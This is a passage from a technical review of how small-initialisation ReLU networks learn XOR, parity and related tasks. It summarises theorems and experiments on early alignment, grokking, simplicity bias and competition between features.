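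Glasgow calculates the early pull by pairing each input with a partner that has the same irrelevant values and both relevant values flipped. Flipping both leaves x_1 x_2 unchanged, so the partners have the same label. The unit's weighted sum consists of a relevant part, r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, and a remainder. If the remainder is larger than r in absolute value, the unit is active on both partners or on neither, and their pulls on w_1 and w_2 cancel. A net pull remains only when r is the larger part, which happens with a probability of about √(2/π) × |r| / |w|, where |w| is the length of w. This probability is 8% when |r| is a tenth of |w|.

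The pull on the relevant weights is thus proportional to how far the unit already leans in the relevant directions. For a positive unit, call the part of w along (1, −1) the signal component and the part along (1, 1) the competing component. For a negative unit, swap the two. Glasgow's result for the early phase is approximately

change in (w_1, w_2) = η × 0.40 × (|a| / |w|) × (signal component − competing component)

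where 0.40 stands for 1/√(2π). Since |a| and |w| stay roughly equal, each step multiplies the signal component by about 1 + 0.40η. The same formula shrinks the competing component, although sampling noise keeps disturbing it. In the two-input example, by contrast, the lean grew by a fixed amount per step, because no irrelevant inputs interfered with when the unit was active.

Because the lean grows by a constant factor at each step, it takes a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η to grow from 1/√d to a size that dominates the unit. Glasgow calls this first of two phases the signal-finding phase. By its end, each of the four input combinations has at least a tenth of all units pointing towards it with a strong signal component.

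In the signal-heavy phase that follows, the output is no longer negligible and units affect each other, but the strong units keep their lead because their output weights grow too. A larger output weight makes the unit's hidden weights grow faster, and larger hidden weights make the output weight grow faster. If a strong unit of size 1 and a weak unit of size 0.01 grow by the same factor, their ratio remains 100 to 1. With fixed output weights, both could instead gain the same amount, and after each had gained 10 their sizes would be 11 and 10.01. Because the strong units keep their lead, a small fraction of units with the right features is enough, and Glasgow notes that the proof would fail if only the hidden weights were trained. Frei and colleagues fixed the output weights, but they needed nearly all units to align and had to stop training early.

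Under Glasgow's theorem, the network's loss on new examples tends to zero as the input dimension d grows, given d times a power of log d training examples. Fixed-feature training, in which hidden units barely move from their starting weights, needs a number of examples proportional to d². No method that treats all rotations of the input space alike can succeed with fewer than d examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't specify the power of the logarithm, so we can't tell from it how large d must be for the advantage to appear in practice.

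### Four balanced blocks

The proof for inputs of +1 and −1 relies on a gap between the examples and the boundary separating the two labels. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, removed this gap. Their inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in each of d dimensions, and the label is −sgn(x_1 x_2), where sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The label changes wherever x_1 or x_2 crosses zero, and examples can lie arbitrarily close to that boundary.

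The starting weight vectors have length θ, a negative power of log d, and the output weights are +θ or −θ at random. For a unit whose starting signal component is not unusually small, the early growth law is

signal after a step = (1 + 0.254 η) × signal before it

up to an error that vanishes as d grows, with 0.254 standing for √2/π^(3/2). The competing component stays bounded by roughly the larger of its starting size and a noise level of (d log d)^(−1/2), and the weights on irrelevant inputs keep a length of about θ. With d = 600 and η = 0.01, a signal component that starts at 1/√d, or 4% of the unit's length, would need about 1,260 steps at this rate to match the rest of the weight vector.

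The law becomes inaccurate as the signal component approaches that size. Units then grow at different speeds, and the size of any single unit is hard to predict. Braun and Imaizumi therefore group the units into four blocks by the same criteria as in the two-input case, the sign of the output weight and the side on which the unit starts along its signal direction. A block's mass is the average, over its units, of output weight size times signal length.

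The four masses remain nearly equal because a quarter turn in the plane of x_1 and x_2 swaps the two labels and leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. A negative unit that starts a quarter turn away from a positive unit therefore follows the same path, rotated. Averages over large blocks agree, apart from sampling noise.

Once the masses are large enough to affect the output, the network is close to

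N × (|x_1 − x_2| − |x_1 + x_2|) / √2

where N is the common mass. This is again the four-unit XOR network, scaled by N. Its output has the right sign everywhere off the boundary, and its size is √2 N times the smaller of |x_1| and |x_2|. Raising N makes the network more confident without moving the boundary.

That growth becomes very slow. For large N, each step multiplies N by 1 + 2ηg, where g lies between two constant multiples of 1/N³. N therefore grows roughly as the cube root of the number of steps, so each doubling takes about eight times as long as the one before. The loss on examples far from the boundary soon becomes almost flat, and most of the remaining pull comes from examples near the boundary, where the pulls from the two labels nearly cancel.

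### What the Gaussian result guarantees

The number of training examples is again d times a power of log d, with a fresh batch at each step. At a particular stopping time, the expected loss on a new example is at most a constant times 1/√(log log d). That expression is 0.73 for d = 600, 0.62 for a million inputs and still 0.43 for 10^100 inputs. The constant is unspecified, and a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.39. The bound therefore shows that the loss vanishes as d goes to infinity, but it does not guarantee a low loss at any dimension an experiment could use. It also does not cover training past the stopping time.

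If |x_1| and |x_2| both exceed a small fixed distance ε, the trained network also classifies the input correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. This guarantee does not cover inputs closer to the boundary, which make up about 15% of the distribution when ε = 0.1.

In a simulation with 600 inputs and 400 units, Braun and Imaizumi found that the units turned towards the four directions, the block masses stayed roughly equal and the weights on irrelevant inputs remained small. The network made errors only very close to the boundary, so it did far better than the bound guarantees. The pictures of the weights leave out units with a weak starting signal, which should contribute little to the output according to the theory.

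Other experiments tested the role of symmetry in producing the balanced blocks. Training succeeded with both uniformly distributed and clustered inputs, provided that the distribution was the same in all four directions. When the variance of the inputs was five times as large along (1, −1) as along (1, 1), the network's units pointed in disordered directions, but it still found the boundary. A network can therefore solve XOR without balanced blocks. Flipping 5% of the labels clearly raised the test loss.

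### Targets with a different early pull

The rule for the early pull applies to any target, but it does not always sort units by input combination. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) trained bias-free networks with Gaussian inputs on the linear target βθ · x, where θ is a fixed vector of length 1 (not the starting scale above) and β is a positive number. The average of label times input over a unit's active half of the inputs is ½βθ, whatever direction the unit points in. Every positive unit therefore turns towards θ and every negative unit towards −θ.

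Two units would be enough to fit this target. With four or more, infinitely many arrangements fit it exactly, including some whose units point in directions other than θ and −θ, and gradient descent would stay at any of them if it started there. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that training from small weights still brings every unit close to θ or −θ.

A unit's starting direction still affects how much of the function it ends up computing. Let B be the component of the unit's starting weight vector along its destination. The unit's final share among units of the same sign is proportional to ((|a| + B)/2)². If two units both start with |a| = 0.01, but one has B = 0.008 and the other has B = −0.004, their shares end up in the ratio 9 to 1. If B were −|a|, the unit would not grow in this approximation. The theorem's assumptions exclude starting directions that point too far away from the destination.

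Hidden units can also specialise after first turning towards the same direction. Li, Wu and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, trained two ReLU units to imitate two fixed ones. Starting from small weights, both trained units first turn towards the direction halfway between the two targets, which carries the strongest signal. They stay near it for a while, then separate, each matching one target unit. In XOR, by contrast, the average of label times input over all examples is zero, so no single direction attracts every unit at the start.

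*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to 25 clusters, each with its own centre and its own input direction that determines the output. The network receives no cluster labels, but a substantial fraction of its hidden units still align with the centre and direction of one cluster, although many others do not. All of these results are for networks with one hidden layer, and *Compressive Sensing* describes extending early alignment to deeper networks as largely open.

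## When specialisation comes late or fails

In the preceding theorems and simulations, units turned towards particular input combinations early in training. Their starting weights were small, the examples were numerous or tightly clustered, and only two inputs or directions determined the label. When one of these conditions fails, a network may fit its training data long before its units specialise, if they specialise at all.

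### Fitting first, specialising later

In grokking, a network classifies all its training examples correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones, and becomes accurate on new ones only after further training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* that this can happen on XOR. They arranged their data in the same four clusters as Frei and colleagues (label +1 at ±μ_1, −1 at ±μ_2) and flipped some of the training labels, but their clusters are much more spread out. In their experiment, the inputs have 40,000 dimensions, each centre has a length of about 35, and the random part of each example has a length of about 200. The network has 1,000 units without biases, and training changes only the hidden weights. About 5% of the 200 training examples have the wrong label.

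After one step of gradient descent, the network acts as a linear classifier, so it fits every training example, including the mislabelled ones, but its accuracy on new examples is close to 50%. The first update is much larger than the starting weights, so each unit's weights become proportional to its output weight times a vector v, the sum of label times input over the examples that activated the unit. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, two units with the same v and opposite output weights together contribute a multiple of v · x, which is linear in x. In practice v differs between units, but each example activates a random half of them, so the differences average out in a wide network. The output is then proportional to S · x, where S is the sum of label times input over all the training examples.

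In 40,000 dimensions this linear function can fit the training set. For a training example x_k, the sum S · x_k includes the example's own label times its squared length, which is about 41,000. The other 199 examples are nearly perpendicular to x_k and together typically contribute about 13,000, with either sign. The sign of the sum therefore nearly always matches the example's label, even if the label is wrong.

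New examples have no such term. A linear function without a bias also has opposite signs at opposite points, but μ_1 and −μ_1 have the same label. The classifier therefore gets one cluster of each opposite pair right and the other wrong.

The units learn the clusters over the following steps. With 50 examples in each cluster, a random unit starts out active on about 25 from each, and the counts for two opposite clusters typically differ by about five. After the first step, a positive unit leans slightly towards, say, μ_1, and by a similar random amount towards μ_2 or −μ_2. The lean towards μ_1 activates the unit on the rest of that cluster, while it stays inactive on the examples from −μ_1 that did not activate it at the start. It is now active on about 50 examples from μ_1 and 25 from −μ_1, so the net pull along μ_1 rises from about five examples' worth to about 25 and stays there.

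The lean towards μ_2 does not build up, because examples labelled −1 correct it, as in the two-input example. Xu and colleagues prove that the useful component grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the competing one stays near its size after the first step, apart from a much slower drift. The useful component soon dominates, so the network becomes accurate on new examples while still fitting the wrong labels.

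The delay comes from the large random part of each example, which lets the network fit the training set before its units have found the clusters. Wrong labels are not the cause, since the theorem also covers training sets without any. Frei and colleagues studied clusters whose centres were farther from the origin relative to the scatter, and found that a network could classify new examples accurately without fitting the wrong labels.

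The theorem applies up to √n steps for n training examples, or 14 steps when n is 200. After that, the proof no longer rules out the mislabelled examples gaining too much influence. The theorem also requires at least n^5.02 dimensions, which is more than 350 billion for 200 examples, even if an unspecified constant is only 1. The experiment is far outside this range, so it supports the mechanism but does not test the theorem's bounds.

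### A longer run on the same data

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) trained networks of 1,000 units on similar data, again with 40,000 dimensions, 200 training examples and 5% of the labels flipped. The plain network fitted all its training examples at step 994 on average, but stayed near chance on new examples for all 5,000 steps. With tiny starting weights it would have fitted the training examples almost at once, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so its starting weights were probably not negligible compared with the updates. The network might still have generalised with longer training.

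Leon then added several mechanisms modelled on the brain. The most effective one, homeostasis, raises a unit's activation threshold when the unit is active on more than 12% of examples and lowers it when the unit is active on fewer. With all the mechanisms switched on, the network fitted the training set at step 219 and classified every test example correctly at step 2,310.

To compare the hidden layers, Leon computed each unit's average activity on each of the four clusters and divided by the total to get four shares. The specialisation score is 1 minus the ratio of the shares' entropy to log 4. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all four clusters, 0.5 for one that responds equally to two and 1 for one that responds to a single cluster. Purity is the largest of the four shares, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1. Activation sparsity is the fraction of cases in which a unit is inactive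 on a training example. The last measure in the table is the average squared distance between the clusters' mean hidden activities, divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own cluster's mean.

| Measure | Plain network | All mechanisms on |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 0.105 | 0.720 |
| Purity | 0.431 | 0.858 |
| Activation sparsity | 0.195 | 0.818 |
| Separation of clusters in the hidden layer | 2.01 | 28.78 |

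Homeostasis directly forces units to be inactive on most examples, which explains part of the rise in sparsity. It does not require the rise in specialisation, because a unit could meet the 12% target by responding to 12% of the examples in every cluster.

However, networks could generalise without high specialisation. Leon repeated the experiment with networks that use only the largest 35% of their input weights. All twelve versions without homeostasis now reached 90% accuracy on new examples, and seven reached 100%, whereas none had done so with all the connections. One of these versions had a specialisation score of only 0.202, much closer to the failed network's 0.105 than to 0.720. Leon's average step counts include only the runs that reached the threshold.

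### The scale of the starting weights

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, systematically varied the starting scale on a same/different task. The network receives two d-dimensional vectors and has to decide whether they are identical. The training examples combine a fixed set of L random vectors, called symbols, while every test example uses new ones, so a network that has only learned to recognise its training symbols will fail the test.

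Tong and Pehlevan divided the output by a number γ and multiplied the learning rate by γ², instead of changing the starting weights. The output of a ReLU network without biases scales with the product of its hidden and output weights, so dividing it by γ has the same effect as dividing all the starting weights by √γ. Their extreme fixed-feature network (γ = 0.00001) is equivalent to their small-initialisation network (γ = 1) with starting weights 316 times larger and a learning rate 100,000 times smaller.

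Four units can solve the task approximately. Let **1** be a vector of d ones. Two positive units have weights (**1**, **1**) and (−**1**, −**1**) on the two input vectors, and two negative units have weights (**1**, −**1**) and (−**1**, **1**). For d = 1 these are the four weight directions of the bias-free XOR network. When the two vectors are identical, the negative units receive zero and the output is positive. When they differ, the output is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, where ρ is the size of the negative output weights relative to the positive ones. This probability is 50% for ρ = 1, 94% for ρ = 10 and 99.4% for ρ = 100.

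The small-initialisation networks learned this structure. In units with positive output weights, the two halves of the weight vector became parallel. In units with negative ones, they pointed in opposite directions, and the negative output weights were generally larger. Tong and Pehlevan derived an approximate formula for test accuracy:

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula gives 91% for three training symbols and 97% for five, whatever the value of d. It comes from a heuristic argument that treats the units as independent random processes, but the simulations matched it closely.

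In the fixed-feature networks, the halves did not line up. Such a network can still use statistical differences between the two kinds of examples, but this takes far more symbols. For example, the sum of all the input components has twice the variance when the two vectors are identical. Tong and Pehlevan proved that, for an infinitely wide network, the number of symbols needed to keep the error low grows no faster than d², and accuracy in their simulations fell as d increased.

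Small initialisation also helped when the network had to compare two bit patterns, or two shapes made of five squares, in an image. On CIFAR-100 photographs, where "same" meant belonging to the same category, networks with smaller starting weights generally needed fewer training categories, but the network with the smallest starting weights performed worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that this network overfitted the limited number of images.

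### When more data stops a network from fitting every point

The number of training examples also affects how many directions the units end up with. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) studied regression with labels y = β · x + noise, where β is a fixed vector, using networks with small initial weights and no biases. If no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin, a wide enough network of this kind can fit every noisy label exactly. With enough examples, however, gradient descent converges to a much simpler solution.

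As in the work of Tsikouras and colleagues on noise-free linear targets, positive units first turn towards β and negative units towards −β. With few examples, the early pull on a unit depends heavily on which examples were sampled, and units can settle in many different directions. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the difference between this pull and its value for infinite data shrinks as √(d log n / n), where n is the number of examples and d the input dimension. Going from 500 to 5,000 examples reduces it by a factor of 2.7. As n grows, the directions in which units can settle come together around β and −β.

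Once all the positive units point nearly the same way, they are active on the same examples, those with β · x > 0. On these examples, their sum is a single linear function, however many units there are. Training changes each unit according to the average of error times input over these examples. This average is zero at the ordinary least-squares fit, the linear function with the smallest total squared error, so all the positive units stop changing there. No unit is active on a different set of examples, so none can bend the function towards individual points. The negative units do the same on the other half of the data.

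The theorem requires on the order of d³ log d examples. It also assumes that no input is nearly perpendicular to β and that each unit's output weight starts at least twice the length of its input weight vector. Boursier and Flammarion dropped these two assumptions in an experiment with five input dimensions and 10,000 units.

| Training examples | Fits every training point? | Units nearly parallel to the least-squares vector |
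|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | 31% |
| 5,000 | No | 91% |

The table counts a unit as nearly parallel if the cosine of its angle with the least-squares vector, ignoring the sign, is at least 0.9. The change came at around 3,000 examples. The network that fitted every point had a much larger error on new data than least squares. With more examples than that, the error came close to the noise level, although a few stray units kept it slightly higher.

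Boursier and Flammarion call this point the optimisation threshold. In earlier work they treated the failure to fit every training point as a drawback, but here it improves the result, because only noise puts the unfitted points off the line. The same collapse onto a few directions would be harmful if the target needed directions that no unit kept. Their proof covers only a linear target, though experiments with a more complex target gave similar results. They also note that networks fit all their training data more often in classification than in regression.

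The cluster experiment of Xu and colleagues is at the opposite extreme, with 200 nearly perpendicular examples in 40,000 dimensions. Boursier and Flammarion note that for n exactly perpendicular examples, the number of directions in which units can settle grows as 2^n.

### Why parities beyond two bits give a weak early signal

With inputs of +1 and −1, the label of three-bit parity is x_1 x_2 x_3 (or its negative). Knowing x_1 does not help predict the label, because x_2 x_3 is equally often +1 and −1. Knowing both x_1 and x_2 does not help either, because x_3 is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A search for single inputs or pairs that correlate with the label therefore finds nothing. More generally, in k-bit parity, any k − 1 of the k relevant bits give no information about the label.

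No single input predicts the label in XOR either, yet training from a small initialisation solves it easily. This is because the early pull on w_1 averages label times x_1 only over the examples that activate the unit. For XOR, label times x_1 equals −x_2, and any unit with some weight on x_2 is active more often for one value of x_2 than for the other, so the average is nonzero. For three-bit parity, label times x_1 equals x_2 x_3, so the pull depends on whether the unit is active more often when x_2 and x_3 agree than when they differ.

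A unit without a bias is active on one of every two opposite inputs, unless some inputs lie exactly on its boundary. Since x_2 x_3 is the same for both, the unit's activity is uncorrelated with x_2 x_3 across the inputs. In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is always linear. For a parity of three, five or any larger odd number of bits, this difference would have to be twice the parity, which is not linear. Such a network therefore cannot represent these parities, and the units need biases.

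With biases, the signal exists but is small. Daniely and Malach (2020) use a counting argument in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* that explains why. Suppose we record a unit's activity on each input as 1 or 0, then average the product of this pattern with each possible parity of the input bits. The squares of these averages add up to the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active, about one half. The signal for a relevant bit is the average for the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. Random weights don't favour this parity over that of any other set of k − 1 of the d bits, so the typical signal is at most √(1/(2N)), where N is the number of such sets.

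| Bits in the parity | Possible sets of the other relevant bits, d = 40 | Limit on the typical pull |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 9,139 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 82,251 | 0.002 |

With N random training examples, chance alone produces a pull of about √(1/(2N)). The true pull on a unit can therefore be distinguished from chance only when N is larger than the number of sets in the middle column. One thousand examples would be enough for two bits and perhaps for three, but not for four. This limit applies to a single unit's first step, and a network may still make progress by combining weak signals from many units and steps.

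### Three to five bits among irrelevant inputs

In *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks*, Guo and Barbu (2020) measured how hard it is for a network to learn a label that depends on the sign of the product of the first k inputs. The inputs are real numbers between −1 and 1. They report AUC, the probability that the network gives a random positive example a higher output than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

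Even without irrelevant inputs, targets that depended on more inputs needed wider networks. With 1,000 training examples, Guo and Barbu chose 4 hidden units for two inputs, 64 for three, and 128 for four and for five, because test AUC peaked at about these sizes. When they trained each of the larger networks from 100 random starting points on the same data, the final losses and test AUCs differed clearly between runs, so many runs had ended in poor solutions.

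Irrelevant inputs made good solutions much harder to find. With 15 inputs in total, test AUC rose with the number of examples but never reached that of networks trained on the relevant inputs alone. Guo and Barbu also counted the random starts a 20-unit network needed, on average, to reach a training AUC of 0.95 on 3,000 examples. This number grew faster than exponentially with the number of inputs, and they concluded that hundreds of irrelevant inputs would make training impractical. Wider networks eventually fitted the training data perfectly, but their test AUC stopped improving early.

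Pruning did help. Guo and Barbu started with 1,024 units, gradually removed those with the smallest output weights after rescaling every input weight vector to length 1, and then removed the inputs with the smallest total weight. The remaining 128-unit network usually did better on the test set than a network trained on the relevant inputs from the start. Networks of this size can therefore compute the function, and the hard part is finding the relevant inputs.

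Leon's more recent experiments include training networks on three-bit parity among 40 inputs of +1 or −1, with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 units. A plain network fitted the training set after 70 passes through the data and classified all 100 test examples correctly after 137, so ordinary training can find three relevant bits among 37 irrelevant ones. These inputs are easier than Guo and Barbu's in one respect, because none of them lie close to the boundary between the labels. With homeostasis and sparse connections together, the network reached the same two milestones after 19 and 22 passes.

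About seven of the 1,000 units were then enough to reproduce the network's classifications of the training set. We cannot tell from this number which design the network had learned, since one unit per input combination would take eight units and the counting design described earlier would take three. Leon took the task from Merrill and colleagues, who had found that a small number of units grow rapidly around the time the network starts to generalise, while most of the others shrink.

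Daniely and Malach made parity easier to learn by changing the inputs. In half of their examples, all the bits are random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all positive or all negative, while the irrelevant bits remain random. Since k is odd, the label there equals the shared sign, so each relevant bit correlates with the label and the irrelevant bits do not. One gradient step then gives a useful fraction of the units nearly equal weights on all the relevant bits and almost none on the others.

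They also prove that fixed features cannot learn these parities efficiently. For any N features chosen in advance, with values between −1 and 1 and an output weight vector no longer than B, some choice of k relevant bits leaves an average loss of at least

½ − √N B / (2^k √2)

The loss here is max(1 − y f(x), 0), which is 1 for a network that always outputs zero. The bound falls to zero only if √N B reaches 724 for ten bits, or about 760 million for thirty. For trained networks, the required size grows only as a power of k, but it is still large. One term in the error bound for a network with 2q units is k^8/√q. If the unspecified constant is taken as 1, this term drops below 1 for three bits only when q exceeds 43 million.

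The useful units in this proof all respond to the same quantity, the sum of the relevant bits, and differ only in how strongly they weight it relative to their biases. The output weights combine their activations to compute parity. As in the counting design, the units are shared, and none is assigned to a single input combination.

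## Competition between features and units shared across contexts

Hidden units that start near zero grow exponentially, and their growth rate depends on how well their activity matches the network's remaining error. Small differences in growth rate become large differences in size, so the feature that reduces the loss fastest ends up with most of the weight. That feature may not be the simplest one, and the units that represent it may not divide the task as a person would.

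### Dormant and active units

*Alternating Gradient Flows* describes this competition as two steps that repeat. It divides the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are near zero, and active ones, which produce the network's output. The residual r(x) = y(x) − f(x) is the error that the active units leave on input x. For a ReLU network with one output, the utility of a dormant unit is

U = average over x of a ReLU(w · x) r(x)

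with the unit's weights scaled so that a² + |w|² = 1. Utility is high when the unit responds, with the right sign, to inputs on which the error is large.

In the first step, every dormant unit turns in the direction that raises its utility, independently of the others. A unit's size, the norm of all its weights, grows at the relative rate 2ηU, where η is the learning rate and U is the unit's utility. If U is constant, the unit takes log(1/ε)/(2ηU) to grow from size ε to size 1. The first unit to reach size 1 becomes active.

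In the second step, the active units adjust together until they cannot lower the loss any further. An active unit can shrink back to near zero during this step. The new residual gives each remaining dormant unit a new utility, and the two steps repeat until no dormant units remain or the loss reaches a local minimum. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with a plateau during each first step and a drop during each second step.

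Suppose one unit has a utility of 0.2, another has a utility of 0.1, and both start at size 0.001. When the first unit reaches size 1, the second is at 0.03. A unit's contribution to the output scales with the square of its size, so the second contributes about a thousandth as much as the first. If both start at 0.000001, the second contributes a millionth as much.

For XOR with inputs of +1 or −1 and no biases, utility has four equal peaks of √2/8, about 0.18, one at each input point, so the starting weights determine which combination the network learns first. If a unit for (1, −1) becomes active, it removes the error at that input, and dormant units that point the same way lose their utility and stop growing. The other three peaks stay the same. With the loss ½(f(x) − y)² averaged over the four inputs, learning each combination lowers the loss by 1/8, and learning all four lowers it from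 1/2 to 0.

The procedure approximates gradient descent with very small steps. For diagonal linear networks, in which each unit receives a single input and has no activation function, *Alternating Gradient Flows* proves that the two agree as the starting weights shrink to zero. There is no general proof, and none of the worked tasks uses a ReLU network.

### Modular addition, one frequency at a time

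One example is addition modulo 20, in which 17 + 5 gives 2. The network received each number as a fixed template of 20 values, shifted cyclically by that number, and had to output the template shifted by the sum. The template was the sum of three cosine waves that completed 1, 3 and 5 cycles over the 20 positions, with Fourier coefficients of magnitude 10, 5 and 2.5. The network had 18 hidden units, each of which squared the weighted sum of its inputs instead of applying a ReLU.

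A unit has the highest utility when its weights on each input number and on the outputs are all cosine waves at the template's strongest frequency. This maximum is proportional to the cube of the frequency's coefficient, so the second frequency, whose coefficient is half as large, starts with an eighth of the utility. Six units are enough to fit one frequency exactly. Once they do, that frequency no longer contributes to the remaining units' utility, and the next strongest frequency gives the highest utility.

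The theory predicts plateaus at losses of 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before the loss reaches zero. In the simulation, the network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its units fell into groups by frequency. Each unit helps to compute the answer for all 400 pairs of numbers, so it is specialised for a frequency rather than a combination of inputs. The derivation assumes that all the units in a group become active at the same moment. The order depends on the template. With the common one-hot coding, which represents a number by a single 1 among zeros, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory does not predict which one the network learns first.

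*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to sequences of k elements from any finite group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The network has to output the combined effect of the whole sequence. One-hidden-layer networks again learn one component at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the elements. The number of units they need grows exponentially with k, whereas a recurrent network can combine the elements one by one in k steps. These results are for polynomial activation functions. With ReLU activations, k units can compute parity, which is the same task for the group with two elements.

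### Simplicity bias

Earlier research called the outcome of this competition simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simple models. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the idea precise by counting the linear pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of a feature. In some of their data sets, a single threshold on one of the 50 inputs separates the two labels. Each of the other inputs has five or seven alternating bands of positive and negative examples, so it needs four or six thresholds.

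To find out which inputs a network relied on, Shah and colleagues replaced the values of some inputs with values from other examples. The network's performance fell to chance when they replaced the simplest input, but its predictions hardly changed when they replaced all the others. The networks used the simplest input even when it was less reliable than the rest. With noise on 10% of the examples, a linear rule on that input can reach at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other inputs allows 100%.

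Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, traced simplicity bias to growth from small weights. They proved that units pointing in the directions with the highest early growth rate outgrow all others, and that the gap widens as the starting weights shrink. These directions depend on the data but not on the width of the network. The proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU.

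The prediction was tested on XOR-like clusters with a network of 4,096 units. When the clusters with different labels lay at right angles to each other, almost all the units ended up pointing at one of the four clusters, and the few others had smaller weights. When the angle was 60 degrees, the units gathered instead in four directions that were each perpendicular to the two clusters with one of the labels. For clusters along ±μ_1 and ±μ_2, the early growth rate of a unit with direction v is proportional to |v · μ_1| − |v · μ_2|, up to its sign. At 60 degrees, pointing straight at μ_1 gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the direction perpendicular to μ_2 gives 0.87. A unit can therefore specialise in one label's clusters without pointing directly at any of them.

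Tsoy and Konstantinov also showed that on XOR-like data, the share of the weights outside the four directions goes to zero as the loss approaches zero. This result assumes that a network of only four units settles with equal weights in all four directions, which they checked by simulation.

Their last experiment tested for this loss of unused features in a ResNet-18, a much deeper image classifier. Each training image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and the digit always matched the photograph's class. In the test images, digits and photographs were paired at random. A simple classifier applied to the network's last layer could identify the photograph's class at most 45% of the time, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. It could identify the digit about 99% of the time. Between epochs 64 and 256, accuracy on the photographs fell by about 8 percentage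 points. Accuracy did not fall when the simple classifier could use weights of any size, but its weights became much larger, so the information about the photographs had probably become weaker without disappearing.

### A linear rule against the XOR solution

By Shah and colleagues' measure, a linear rule is always simpler than an XOR rule. However, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, found that ReLU networks sometimes learn the XOR solution even though a linear rule would work. They added a third input to XOR, equal to the label times a number Δ:

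| x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Δ | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | Δ | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |

If Δ is zero, this is ordinary XOR. If Δ is positive, the sign of x_3 gives the label.

Jarvis and colleagues compared two ways of solving the task with gated linear networks. The hidden units in these networks are linear, and a fixed rule switches each one on or off for each input. A pathway is a group of units that are on for the same inputs. The linear solution has two pathways, one for the two positive examples and one for the two negative examples. The XOR solution has four, one for each example.

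A ReLU network can implement both a unit shared by the positive examples and a unit specific to one of them. A unit with weights (0, 0, 1) is active on exactly the two positive examples. A unit with weights (1, −1, Δ) has a weighted sum of 2 + Δ² on its own example, Δ² − 2 on the other positive example and −Δ² on the negative ones, so it is active only on its own example when Δ is below √2 (about 1.41).

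How fast a pathway learns depends on s, the length of the average of label times input over the examples for which it is on. As before, the average divides by all four examples. For the pathway that covers both positive examples, the XOR parts of the inputs cancel:

¼ [(1, −1, Δ) + (−1, 1, Δ)] = (0, 0, Δ/2), so s = Δ/2

For a pathway with one example, nothing cancels, but the average includes only that example:

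¼ (1, −1, Δ), so s = ¼ √(2 + Δ²)

The strength of a pathway is the product of its input and output weights along its direction. It follows the curve

strength at time t = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d q)) exp(−2st/τ))

Here q is the starting strength, d is the average squared size of the pathway's inputs along its direction, and τ is a time constant that is smaller for larger learning rates. The strength first grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, then levels off at s/d, where the pathway fits its examples. When the starting weights are small, the exponential phase takes up nearly all the training time, so the network learns the solution with the larger s first.

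| Δ | s, two pathways (linear) | s, four pathways (XOR) | Faster solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | XOR |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 | XOR |
| 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.408 | equal |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | linear |

The two values are equal when 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², which gives Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.816.

Jarvis and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units on the task, with starting weights of about 0.00002 and a range of values of Δ. The networks' loss curves matched those of the faster solution throughout training, and the switch came near the predicted value. At Δ = 0.5, the two labels are 1 apart along the third input, yet the networks used one group of units per input combination.

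Linear and XOR units can both be present at the start, since positive units can turn towards either (0, 0, 1) or (1, −1, Δ). At Δ = 0.5, XOR units grow in strength at 1.5 times the rate of linear units, so when the XOR units have grown a million-fold, the linear ones have grown only ten-thousand-fold. The XOR units then fit the labels, which leaves no error for the linear units to reduce.

This is consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose simple input had values up to 1 in size, similar to those of the other inputs. With the third input, the network learns XOR instead of the simple rule only when the simple rule's input is small compared with the XOR inputs. Which feature a network learns therefore depends on the size of the inputs as well as the number of pieces in the decision boundary.

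### The same switch from weight cost

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* gives another explanation for the switch. It calculates which solution fits the labels exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights, rather than which one learns faster.

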